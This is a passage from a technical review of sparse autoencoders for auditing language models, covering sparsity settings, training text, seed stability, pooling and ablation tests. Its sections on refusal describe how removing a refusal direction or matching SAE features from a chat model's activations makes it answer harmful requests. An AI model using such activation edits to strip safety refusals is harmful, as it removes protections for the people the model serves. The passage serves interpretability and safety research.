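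Which features get mixed depends on correlations in the text, which are the same for every seed. Two auditors who both set L0 too low might therefore find the same mixtures and take their agreement as confirmation. This might also partly explain why dictionaries with a small $k$ overlap more between seeds, though that is a conjecture.

### Why nobody can read the true L0 off a real model

If many features contain a little of the same common direction, they lean towards one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose to train SAEs at a range of L0 values and compute, for each dictionary, the average cosine between its own features:

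$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right| .$$

In the toy model this average was lowest at the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models $c_{dec}$ rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks in which the classifier may use only a few features. Most of the open SAEs they checked on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100. If the result carries over to other models, the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries, with L0 values of 50 and 100, may also be too sparse.

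This estimate has some independent support from the benchmark, but it is still rough. The Llama curve has a clear minimum, but the curve for layer 5 of Gemma is nearly flat over a wide range above 200. At layer 12 of Gemma, the lowest point was around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU, so two auditors using the same method with different architectures would choose different values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust $c_{dec}$ more for ruling out clearly wrong settings than for finding the best one.

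The harder problem is that "the true L0" may not be a single number. The researchers chose how many properties were present in the toy model, but nobody has a list of the properties in a language model, which the SAE is supposed to find. The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. In the toy model, the best L0 for an SAE with only 25 features was about 7.6, because an SAE that narrow can't represent the rarer half of the properties. The right L0 can also differ between features. On Gemma, some features seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200 and others seemed more mixed, which suggests that the setting was too low for some and too high for others.

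The argument for $c_{dec}$ also assumes that the true directions are at right angles, or overlap only at random. If a network gives related concepts similar directions, the correct dictionary also has a higher $c_{dec}$, and a different dictionary could have the lowest value.

An auditor could instead choose the L0 that works best for the task, but the best L0 can depend on how performance is measured. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) used SAE features to adjust causal estimates for differences between texts. Sparser SAEs generally gave more accurate estimates, while denser ones gave confidence intervals that contained the true value more often. With an L1 penalty, the sparsity setting also affects feature strengths. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that at an L0 of about 22, the penalty shrank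 them by roughly 25%, enough to change which texts pass a fixed threshold.

### One chat model, two kinds of text

An analyst must also choose the text used to train the dictionary. Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on different text collections shared only 26 to 59% of their features, but an auditor can't tell from this figure whether the missing features matter. Checking that requires a direction known to matter, such as the one for refusal. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model declines a request. Removing it from the activations stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Researchers find the direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

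Kissane and colleagues used this direction as a benchmark in an interim report later that year. They trained two ReLU SAEs with the same settings on the middle layer of a small model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each SAE had a width of 32,768 and used 400 million training tokens. They trained one on the Pile, which consists mainly of web pages, books and code, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations between people and chatbots.

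By the usual measures the SAEs were similar. Each explained about 81% of the variance on its own kind of text and about 75% on the other's. On refusal they were far apart:

- **Reconstruction.** Kissane and colleagues passed the harmful and harmless prompts through each SAE and recomputed the difference. The chat SAE's version was much closer to the true direction. A single chat feature approximated the direction better than 32 features from the web SAE did together.
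- **Meaning.** The two chat features that contributed most were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The web SAE's top features were active at the end of a chatbot's answer and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.
- **Steering.** From each dictionary they took the feature closest to the refusal direction and removed its direction while the model answered 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat feature suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The web feature, which seemed to respond to mentions of harm such as "bomb", worked less well.

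The training text mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on conversations for the base model, which has had no chat training, came closer to the refusal direction than an SAE trained on the Pile for the chat model. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination, so seeds could explain part of the difference in any one comparison. But an SAE trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also beat the SAE trained on the Pile, and chance is unlikely to explain why chat text did better every time.

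### What has held up since 2024

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar effect on Gemma 2 9B, a model about 18 times as large. They wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks absent from the detector's training data. Their existing SAEs had been trained on web text formatted as a user's prompt. When they trained these SAEs further on real chat, the best single feature detected harmful requests significantly better. Training SAEs from scratch on chat worked about equally well.

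But chat data closed only about half the gap to a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the whole activation and was almost perfect on this task. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, or that the SAE may fail to learn the concept. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the test is weak evidence about the quality of SAEs, since even a perfect decomposition might not give a better classifier than an ordinary probe. One of the team replied that they would have accepted slightly worse results, but that such a large gap suggests the SAE lacks the right concepts. Marks is right that doing worse than a probe doesn't prove a dictionary is incomplete, but an auditor who read only one feature would still miss harmful requests that a probe would catch.

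The claim that web-text SAEs mostly fail on refusal needs more qualification. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 features on 2 billion tokens of web text, using the base version of Gemma 2 2B. They then ranked its features by how much more active they were on harmful than on harmless prompts in the chat version, and combined the top ones to approximate the refusal direction:

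| Features combined | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.51 |

The top feature is almost unrelated to refusal, as in the first study. But when Galichin and colleagues removed the combination of 64 features from the activations, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from about 100% to about 10%, as low as with the true direction. Adding the combination made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The web dictionary could therefore express refusal, but only through dozens of features, which they found by comparing harmful with harmless prompts. An auditor who read the feature descriptions one by one would probably not have found refusal.

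It has also become less certain that an SAE should represent refusal with a single feature. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes features that several categories of refusal share from features specific to one. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), an SAE for general text splits the refusal direction into features for hedging, official language, polite phrasing and apology. Only one of these features writes the opening word that has the causal effect. If refusal has several parts, spreading it over several features is partly correct, and a test that rewards a single matching feature is too strict.

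### Training on the model's own text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs are unstable partly because analysts train them on text unlike anything the model has learned to handle. So they had each model generate about 100 million tokens, starting from only the start-of-text token, and trained TopK SAEs on that text with two seeds. They measured stability by counting the features shared between the seeds, comparing only decoder directions.

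SAEs trained on Pythia 2.8B's own text shared 29% of their features, compared with 13 to 22% for SAEs trained on three collections of instructions and answers. On Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text and two of the collections each gave 71%, ten percentage points more than the third collection. These models have had no chat training, so instructions are unusual text for them, and the result doesn't show that chat text would make an SAE for a chat model less stable.

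Against web text it mostly lost:

| Features shared between two seeds | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb (web pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Cho and colleagues write that their method scored lower than both web collections on every model, but on GPT-2 it scored slightly higher than FineWeb. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so differences of a point or less mean little. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models learned. The generated text may also be too narrow, since for most models its opening words covered less than a tenth of the vocabulary.

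The large differences between rows probably have little to do with the training text. Llama 3B, Llama 8B and Pythia 2.8B had lower learning rates than the other models, and 100 to 150 million tokens is a short run, so their dictionaries may not have finished training.

SAEs trained on the models' own text did better on other measures. Classifiers that used them beat those that used web-text SAEs in 12 of 18 comparisons. In five of seven models, they also had fewer features that were active on more than a tenth of random token sequences. Cho and colleagues take such activity as a sign that a feature doesn't reflect the model. An auditor who wanted repeatable features would thus choose web text, one who wanted accurate classifiers might choose the model's own text, and one looking for refusal would choose conversations.

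### From "not found" to "absent"

Two auditors can therefore examine the same model and disagree about whether it has a feature for refusal, because one used conversations as training data and the other used web pages. The auditor who found the feature can test it by removing it. The other auditor's failed search doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, because a search can fail for several reasons even when the model represents it.

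An SAE may lack a feature for a concept because the concept is too rare in the training data. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), SAEs for an image model were trained on photographs of birds, very few of which had purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved for that label showed such a bird. Even common concepts can lack features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their widest dictionary.

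The SAE may also have spread the concept over many features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simple model in which a broad behaviour, such as reasoning, usually comes with a fixed cue, such as the word "wait". In this model, an L1 penalty favours a feature for the cue and scatters the rest of the behaviour over many weak features. Alternatively, a narrower feature may have absorbed the cases the auditor tested.

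A failed search can be weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, as a rough calculation shows. Let $s$ be the probability that the search finds a feature if the model represents the concept, and assume it never finds one otherwise. A failed search then multiplies the odds that the concept is present by $1 - s$. If the odds were even and $s$ is 0.6, as for the boroughs, the probability falls from 50% to 29%. For a rare concept with an $s$ of 0.1, it falls only to 47%. A second search helps if it fails for independent reasons, but another dictionary trained on the same web text would probably miss the same rare concepts, whatever its seed.

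*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a search through all 32,768 features in a dictionary for a sign that the model was making up an answer. The search found only features for topic, phrasing and format. The paper concludes only that the dictionary contains no confabulation marker, which leaves open whether the model has one. An audit report that said "the model has no such feature" would make a much stronger claim on the same evidence.

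An auditor who keeps widening the dictionary until a feature matches a label may find a match that does not depend on training. With the bird photographs, the best match between a label and a feature improved steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, even for an untrained SAE. Random dictionaries also match each other better when they are wider. An auditor who reports finding a feature therefore also needs to show that it matches the label better than the best feature in an untrained dictionary of the same width.

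## Can training be changed so that independent runs agree?

An auditor can disclose the text, width and sparsity setting behind a dictionary, but a second auditor who copies all three will still get partly different features from a new seed. Longer training reduces the difference without removing it, so researchers have also changed the SAE itself or the way they train it. The changes target different causes of disagreement:

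| Change | Cause it targets |
|---|---|
| Give the features a fixed order | Permutation |
| Nest small dictionaries inside a large one | Splitting and absorption |
| Penalise large weights | Redundant features |
| Allow negative strengths and discourage overlap | Basis choice |
| Tie each feature's encoder to its decoder | Poor optimisation |
| Tie features to data points | Basis choice |
| Keep the features that recur across many runs | Any of these, by selection afterwards |

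Basis choice means that several sets of directions describe the same region of activation space about equally well.

### Nesting and ordering

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE to counter splitting and absorption. Its first few features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so does each larger group that contains them, like a set of Russian dolls. Apart from a term that revives dead features, the loss is

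$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\| x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of group sizes and $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features.

The word "short" again has the activation $p + c$. If the smallest group has room for "begins with S" but not for "short", its squared error is 1 when the broad feature is active, because only $c$ is missing, and 2 when the broad feature is inactive. The full dictionary can still reconstruct the activation perfectly under absorption, but the small group's larger error now raises the loss. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reduced absorption, but reconstruction was slightly worse and training took somewhat longer.

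Less absorption doesn't necessarily mean more agreement between seeds. Wang and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with their own ordered SAE, in which every additional feature starts a new group. They used artificial data with 100 true directions in 80 dimensions, and ten seeds for each design:

| Average cosine | Between two seeds | With the true directions |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
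| Matryoshka, fixed group sizes | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random group sizes | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Nesting alone didn't help here, while ordering raised both agreement and accuracy. The TopK runs resembled each other more than they resembled the truth, so they must have shared some of their errors. The ordered runs' errors seem unrelated. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.81 with a third and deviate from it in unrelated ways, their cosine with each other is about $0.81^2 = 0.66$, which is what Wang and colleagues measured.

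The gain mostly disappeared on a real model. With 4,096 features on Gemma 2 2B, the ordered SAEs agreed less overall than the Matryoshka SAEs. They agreed more only on features early in the order, and their lead over the version with random group sizes disappeared by the first 2,048 features. Matching features across runs already undoes any reordering, so a fixed order can raise the average cosine only if it also makes runs learn the same directions. Ordered SAEs also took more compute to train and reconstructed slightly worse.

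Another approach is to train one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$. On layer 7 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that this cut the share of unstable features from 10% to 3% and raised the share of stable ones from 52% to 72%, while explained variance fell from 89.2% to 87.6%. Judging by their other runs, a plain TopK SAE with a smaller $k$ and the same 87.6% explained variance would have about 7% unstable features, so worse reconstruction accounts for only part of the drop in unstable features.

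### Penalising the weights

Large dictionaries may contain more features than the data can pin down. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a penalty on the size of the weights,

$$\lambda_w \left( \|W_{enc}\|^2 + \|W_{dec}\|^2 \right),$$

to the usual loss. Their decoder directions always have length 1, so in practice the penalty acts on the encoder. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia 70M, using three seeds, and counted shared features by the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose. The shared proportion rose from under 2% to about 35%.

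Those percentages exclude dead features, and the penalty leaves about 90% of the dictionary dead. At a $k$ of 40, only 1,699 features remained active. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, which is closer to a doubling than to the more than tenfold increase in the percentages.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by finding a suitable smaller width. Narrow dictionaries do agree better in other experiments, and training a plain SAE with about 1,700 features would test this explanation. Their baseline is also unusually poor. Before they added the penalty, the average best-match cosine was at most 0.32, while random directions would give a little under 0.20. Lim and colleagues found most features stable on the same model with a $k$ of 64, though they used a narrower dictionary and a looser rule for counting a feature as stable.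 Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing a poorly trained baseline.

When Jedryszek and Crook added a surviving feature's direction to the model's activations, the output shifted towards the feature's described meaning in 13% of trials, compared with 6% without the penalty. But this comparison excludes 115 of the 300 surviving features they sampled, which had no valid description. An auditor would also have to accept the loss of most of the dictionary.

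### Constraining the encoder and the strengths

Nelson and colleagues started from the conditions under which a dictionary is identifiable and changed the TopK SAE to come closer to them. The first change keeps the $k$ strengths that are largest in absolute size, including negative ones, so that one feature can do the work of two nearly opposite ones. The second adds a penalty that pushes features towards right angles if they are active together. The third is the more powerful encoder that did so well on artificial data. On Pythia 160M, with 4,096 features and a $k$ of 40, they got these results:

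| Design | Average cosine between seeds | Active features in common, of 40 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 23 | 0.166 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.873 | 31 | 0.177 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.858 | 28 | 0.179 |
| Powerful encoder added | 0.797 | 22 | 0.148 |

Allowing negative feature strengths was the simplest change and gave the most agreement, although on the image model DINOv2 it raised the average cosine similarity only from 0.836 to 0.862. It also makes features harder to label, because one feature may stand for two different things depending on its sign. On a benchmark that removes an unwanted concept from a classifier by switching features off, the score fell from 0.381 to 0.330.

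Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain how each feature's encoder row $e_i$ relates to its decoder direction $d_i$. If a single feature is to reconstruct the activation $\alpha d_i$ exactly, without biases, the encoder has to return $\alpha$, which requires

$$e_i \cdot d_i = 1 .$$

In ordinary SAEs this product is near 1 for many features and near 0 for many others, which tend to be harder to interpret. Aligned training holds it at 1 for every feature by training a free vector $a_i$ and computing

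$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\, d_i .$$

This method adds no hyperparameters. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 features and $k = 20$, aligned runs had more similar decoder directions than standard runs throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung plot this gap but don't count shared features, so their result isn't comparable to the 30% or 42% that Paulo and Belrose report. Reconstruction also improved, and almost no features died.

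Their explanation is that the constraint leaves less room for runs with different seeds to diverge. But it removes only one degree of freedom from an encoder row of 2,304 numbers, so easier optimisation seems a likelier cause. The comparison covers only 50 million tokens, which is short for a dictionary this wide. The gap widened over that period, but aligned training might still just reach the same level of agreement sooner, rather than a higher one.

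### Features tied to data points

The most striking improvement came from Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, who worked on image models. They group the activations with k-means, take the average of each group (its centroid), and build every feature from those averages:

$$D = WC + \Lambda .$$

In this equation the rows of $D$ are the features and the rows of $C$ are the centroids, which stay fixed. Each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that sum to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a small, bounded correction. Tying the features to real data is meant to keep them from pointing in arbitrary directions. On DINOv2 the average cosine similarity between runs rose from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93, while explained variance barely changed, from 89.5% to 89.3%.

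Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the gain to the dictionary's starting point. $W$ begins as the identity matrix, so every feature starts exactly at a centroid. All runs use the same centroids, so their archetypal dictionaries are identical before training. The seed still changes the encoder's starting weights and the order of the data. In the TopK runs, it also changes the starting dictionary.

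To separate the constraint from the shared start, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same centroids as its starting directions. The table converts their distances into average cosines:

| | DINOv2: cosine | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia 160M: cosine | Pythia 160M: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 57% | 0.80 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 54% | 0.83 | 76% |
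| TopK, shared start | 0.93 | 57% | 0.89 | 91% |

Shared initialization alone produced more agreement and better reconstruction than the archetypal design. Brzozowski and Chung then removed the shared initialization by drawing $W$ and $\Lambda$ at random for each run. After 50 million tokens on Pythia 160M, the average nearest-neighbour cosine was about 0.65 for archetypal SAEs and 0.83 for TopK, so the archetypal constraint slowed the runs' convergence toward each other. They distinguish stability, the agreement between runs at the end of training, from stabilization, the convergence of runs that started from different initializations.

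The measure can inflate agreement too. Activations often have a large average, and centroids inherit it. Suppose that two features differ completely, with directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1 at right angles, but that both also contain an average $\mu$ of length 3 at right angles to them. Their cosine is then

$$\frac{(\mu + u)\cdot(\mu + v)}{\|\mu + u\|\,\|\mu + v\|} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.9 .$$

The effect was smaller in the real data. The average cosine between different centroids was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2, and it fell to about zero once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their activations, which would have removed the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. This doesn't affect the experiments on the shared start, which subtract the average activation throughout.

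The experiments behind this criticism were fairly small, using images of rabbits for DINOv2, a single layer of Pythia and the default settings. The criticism also doesn't contradict the other results of Fel and colleagues. When they trained SAEs on collages of known objects, single features of the archetypal SAE identified the objects with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. The design may therefore have merits for images even if it doesn't make runs converge. On text, Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get it to reconstruct competitively.

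Wang and colleagues observed a similar effect. Two ordered SAEs trained with the same seed on different text had an average cosine similarity of 0.8, apparently in part because features late in the order had hardly moved from their shared initialization.

### Agreement is not accuracy

An analyst could easily make runs agree perfectly by freezing the decoder at the same random directions in every run and training only the encoder. Every pair of runs would then have an average cosine similarity of 1, but the dictionary would contain no information about the network.

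Less artificial methods can have the same weakness. In the comparison by Fel and colleagues, an older technique, convex non-negative matrix factorisation, had a stability of 0.93, as high as the archetypal SAE, but explained only 55% of the variance. Even runs that agree and reconstruct well may not have isolated individual concepts, because the results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that runs with too few active features can all learn the same mixtures of correlated concepts.

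Agreement between runs is stronger evidence that their dictionaries are correct when wrong dictionaries are less likely to agree. Suppose that correct dictionaries always agree and that wrong ones agree with probability $q$. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the dictionaries are correct by $1/q$. If the runs start from different initializations and nothing in training forces them to agree, $q$ may be small and agreement is good evidence. If they share a frozen decoder, $q$ is 1 and agreement is no evidence. Correlations in the text raise $q$ even for runs with different initializations, so no number of seeds can rule out a shared mistake.

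A constraint can still be useful if it matches the network's actual structure. The ordered SAE did better on artificial data because some true features were more common than others, so the order reflected a real difference in frequency. Nobody knows the full list of true features in a language model, so an analyst has to judge a constraint by indirect signs, such as whether runs from different starting points converge faster with it and whether reconstruction stays accurate.

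### Pooling many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues kept the training objective unchanged and selected features after training. They collected the features of up to 96 GPT-2 dictionaries, merged those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and estimated how often each one reappeared. They then built a new dictionary from the 16,384 most frequent features and tuned it on about 2 million tokens.

This kind of selection works because few features have a moderate chance of appearing in any one run. If an auditor trains ten dictionaries and keeps the features that appear in at least five, a feature with a 90% chance of appearing in each run is almost always kept, while one with a 5% chance is kept about six times in 100,000. Two auditors with separate sets of runs would therefore make the same decision about nearly all such features.

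In the experiment, a modest number of source runs was enough for stable features to dominate the new dictionary. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and its scores on standard benchmarks were mixed but close. The accuracy of single-feature classifiers rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and the average score of the feature descriptions rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Scores on two tests of how cleanly one can remove a concept fell, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. By contrast, when Gerasimov and colleagues changed the loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, instability fell but reconstruction became much worse.

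Training ten source dictionaries for pooling takes ten times the compute of training one. Pooling also doesn't make every feature stable. In one of the pooled dictionaries, the least common features reappeared with a probability of about 0.3, and tuning made some features less stable again, presumably because less reproducible directions help reconstruction. Pooling also discards features that are real but hard to identify, like the 20 that shared a plane in the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues. An auditor searching for a rare behaviour could therefore lose the relevant feature.

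Even so, pooling is the best-supported method so far, because it combines runs that start from different weights and the pooled dictionary keeps its explained variance. A direct test for auditing would be to build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and count the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated pooling on one layer of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Among methods that need only one run, aligned training has improved agreement on the largest language model so far, Gemma 2 2B, which has fewer than 3 billion parameters.

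## Do the differences change what an analyst would conclude?

The choice of features matters to an audit only if a different set would have changed what the audit concludes about the model. Analysts whose dictionaries share few features might still reach the same finding, and removing features that point in the same direction might have different effects. Because counting shared features doesn't show whether findings agree, some researchers have compared the findings directly.

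### Removing a feature and its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect on a network. The networks were two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector per patch. Li removed a feature by subtracting its strength times its direction from every activation at one layer, then ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output, $\delta$. Removing the feature's match in an SAE with another seed gave a second change, $\delta'$. The output error compares the two over a set of images that the SAEs had not seen:

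$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}.$$

A pair passes this output test if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, so the two changes can differ by no more than half the size of the first. If removing the match changes the output in the same direction but only half as much, $\epsilon$ is exactly 0.25 and the pair just passes.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each, and paired every sampled feature with its match in the other four. That gave 2,560 pairs per setting:

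| Setting | Active features | Both cosines above 0.7 | Pass the output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 552 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 76 | 79% | 70% |

Chance doesn't explain these passes. When Li matched features to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed. The choice of 0.25 as the bound doesn't affect the order of the settings. With a bound of 0.1, the pass rate ranged from 8% in the lowest setting to 61% in the highest, and with a bound of 0.5, it ranged from 16% to 75%.

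Every pair that passed the test in these settings had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, close to the strict rule Paulo and Belrose use to count shared features. But many pairs that met this rule failed the test, including 208 of 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2. So, at least in these settings, the share of features that recur overstates the share that do the same thing.

Two features can point the same way and act differently because a feature is a direction together with a rule for when it is active. At the layer where Li removed the features, the error is

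$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' strengths across all activations, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose that two features have identical directions and equal overall strength, so $c = r = 1$, but one responds to dogs' ears and the other to the ears of dogs and some cats. If that lowers $\rho$ to 0.8, the error is $2 - 1.6 = 0.4$, well above the bound.

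The formula also shows how loose the usual threshold is. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51 at this layer, even if the two features are always active together. To reach 0.25, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. As an extreme check, Li copied each SAE, keeping its decoder directions but shuffling its encoder rows. All 640 pairs in each setting had a decoder cosine of 1, and none passed.

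This error at the layer takes little compute to measure, and it predicted the result of the output test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One exception had an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, and the mismatch persisted on new images, so features that look interchangeable at one layer can still diverge later in the network.

Feature splitting explains few of the failures. Li also replaced the missing match with a fitted weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, but the three pass counts rose only from 304 to 345, 1,057 to 1,104, and 1,790 to 1,852.

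The three settings provide limited evidence. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, the SAE with 552 active features was hardly sparse, and language models may behave differently. A match can also fail the output test and still lead an analyst to the same conclusion. For example, if an auditor claims that removing a feature makes a model refuse less often, a match with 40% of the effect fails the test but supports the claim.

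### Findings that survive a change of dictionary

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report a stable finding from very unstable dictionaries. They studied small networks that solve equations from physics, such as the heat equation. They trained three networks for each of six equations, and three SAEs with 512 features on each network. When they matched features one-to-one between SAEs of the same network, the average cosine similarity was 0.35, and only 1.5% of the pairs exceeded 0.7. Two random dictionaries of this size in the 128-dimensional activation space would average about 0.25 after the same matching, so the agreement was only moderately better than chance.

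Removing an SAE feature changed a network's solution mainly within a limited region of space and time. Patil and colleagues measured the fraction of the domain that contained 80% of the change. It averaged 32% for SAE features and 59% for principal component directions, and was smaller for SAE features in all six equations. They conclude that this localisation is a property of the network, not of any particular SAE.

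That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The paper reports stability across retrained physics networks but does not compare localisation between SAEs trained on the same network. It puts the spread below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites lists spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, perhaps because the table also mixes different physical quantities. More importantly, the output of these networks is a linear function of the layer studied, so removing a feature changes the output at each point by the feature's strength there times a constant. Any feature active only in a small region will therefore affect the output only in that region, whatever it represents. In four of the six equations, the features that best tracked a physical quantity were less localised than other features of similar activity. The stable finding may therefore be mostly about sparse features in general.

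A better-supported case comes from a very small dictionary. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) looked for the steps that reasoning models use, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. They averaged the activations over each sentence of a model's written reasoning and trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 features on the averages. For one 7-billion-parameter model, they retrained a 15-feature SAE with five seeds. On average, about 14 of the 15 features (93%) matched between two runs, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.89.

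With so few features, an SAE can capture only the largest differences between sentences, and every run gains most by capturing the same ones. Peng and colleagues found a similar match rate, 92%, for their 512-feature dictionaries. But stability across seeds doesn't determine how long the list of reasoning steps should be. Venhoff and colleagues scored many dictionary sizes and chose one with 5 to 15 features for each model, and an analyst who preferred 10 features to 15 would report a shorter list.

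Venhoff and colleagues' main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact list of step types. They built a steering direction for each type and used these directions to steer a base model without reasoning training, choosing when to steer from the reasoning model's activations. This recovered about 76% of the gain from reasoning training for models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% for models trained on another model's worked answers. The comparison covers nine pairs of models with separately trained dictionaries, and the contrast appears at both sizes where the two kinds of training can be compared. They kept the best of three sets of directions for each model, which may inflate the percentages but is unlikely to produce such a large gap.

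### The same test with another family of SAEs

Many auditors will download a dictionary instead of training one, and the published families differ in far more than their seeds. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared families on features that respond to a single word and its variants. These features make a clean test because removing one has a clear expected effect, which is to lower the model's score for that word.

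In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE family and layer, the drop was significantly larger than for random features of similar strength. The direction of the effect was therefore usually the same across models and families.

The apparent importance of a feature differed between the LlamaScope and GemmaScope dictionaries. Cho and colleagues removed a feature from a layer, ranked all words by the scores that can be read off that layer, and checked whether the relevant word's rank stayed within twice its earlier value. It did for 96% to 98% of LlamaScope features, which suggests that these features are redundant. The figure for GemmaScope features was mostly between 62% and 71%, which suggests that the model relies on them more.

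Part of this gap may come from the models, because the LlamaScope dictionaries were for Llama-based models and the GemmaScope ones were for Gemma models. But the dictionary family also changed the results within a single model, Gemma 3 1B. The figure was 91% with GemmaScope dictionaries and 68% with BatchTopK ones, and removal had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope and 18 of 25 with BatchTopK. On Gemma 2 2B, the two families gave almost the same results.

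For the same words, BatchTopK features had larger effects than GemmaScope features, which use JumpReLU, but the cause is unclear. In a smaller comparison of SAEs that differed only in their activation function, JumpReLU features had larger effects than TopK features. That leaves the training text, the width and the rest of the training recipe as possible causes. Cho and colleagues advise analysts to repeat their removal tests whenever they switch SAE families.

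### Controls with nothing to find

Analysts can agree on a finding that their method would produce for any network. To rule this out, they need a negative control, a case known to lack what they are looking for.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability has similar problems and that analysts should run the same method on networks with random weights. If a method scores $T$ on the real network and the analyst builds $B$ random ones, the p-value is

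$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least } T\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for a test at the usual 5% level.

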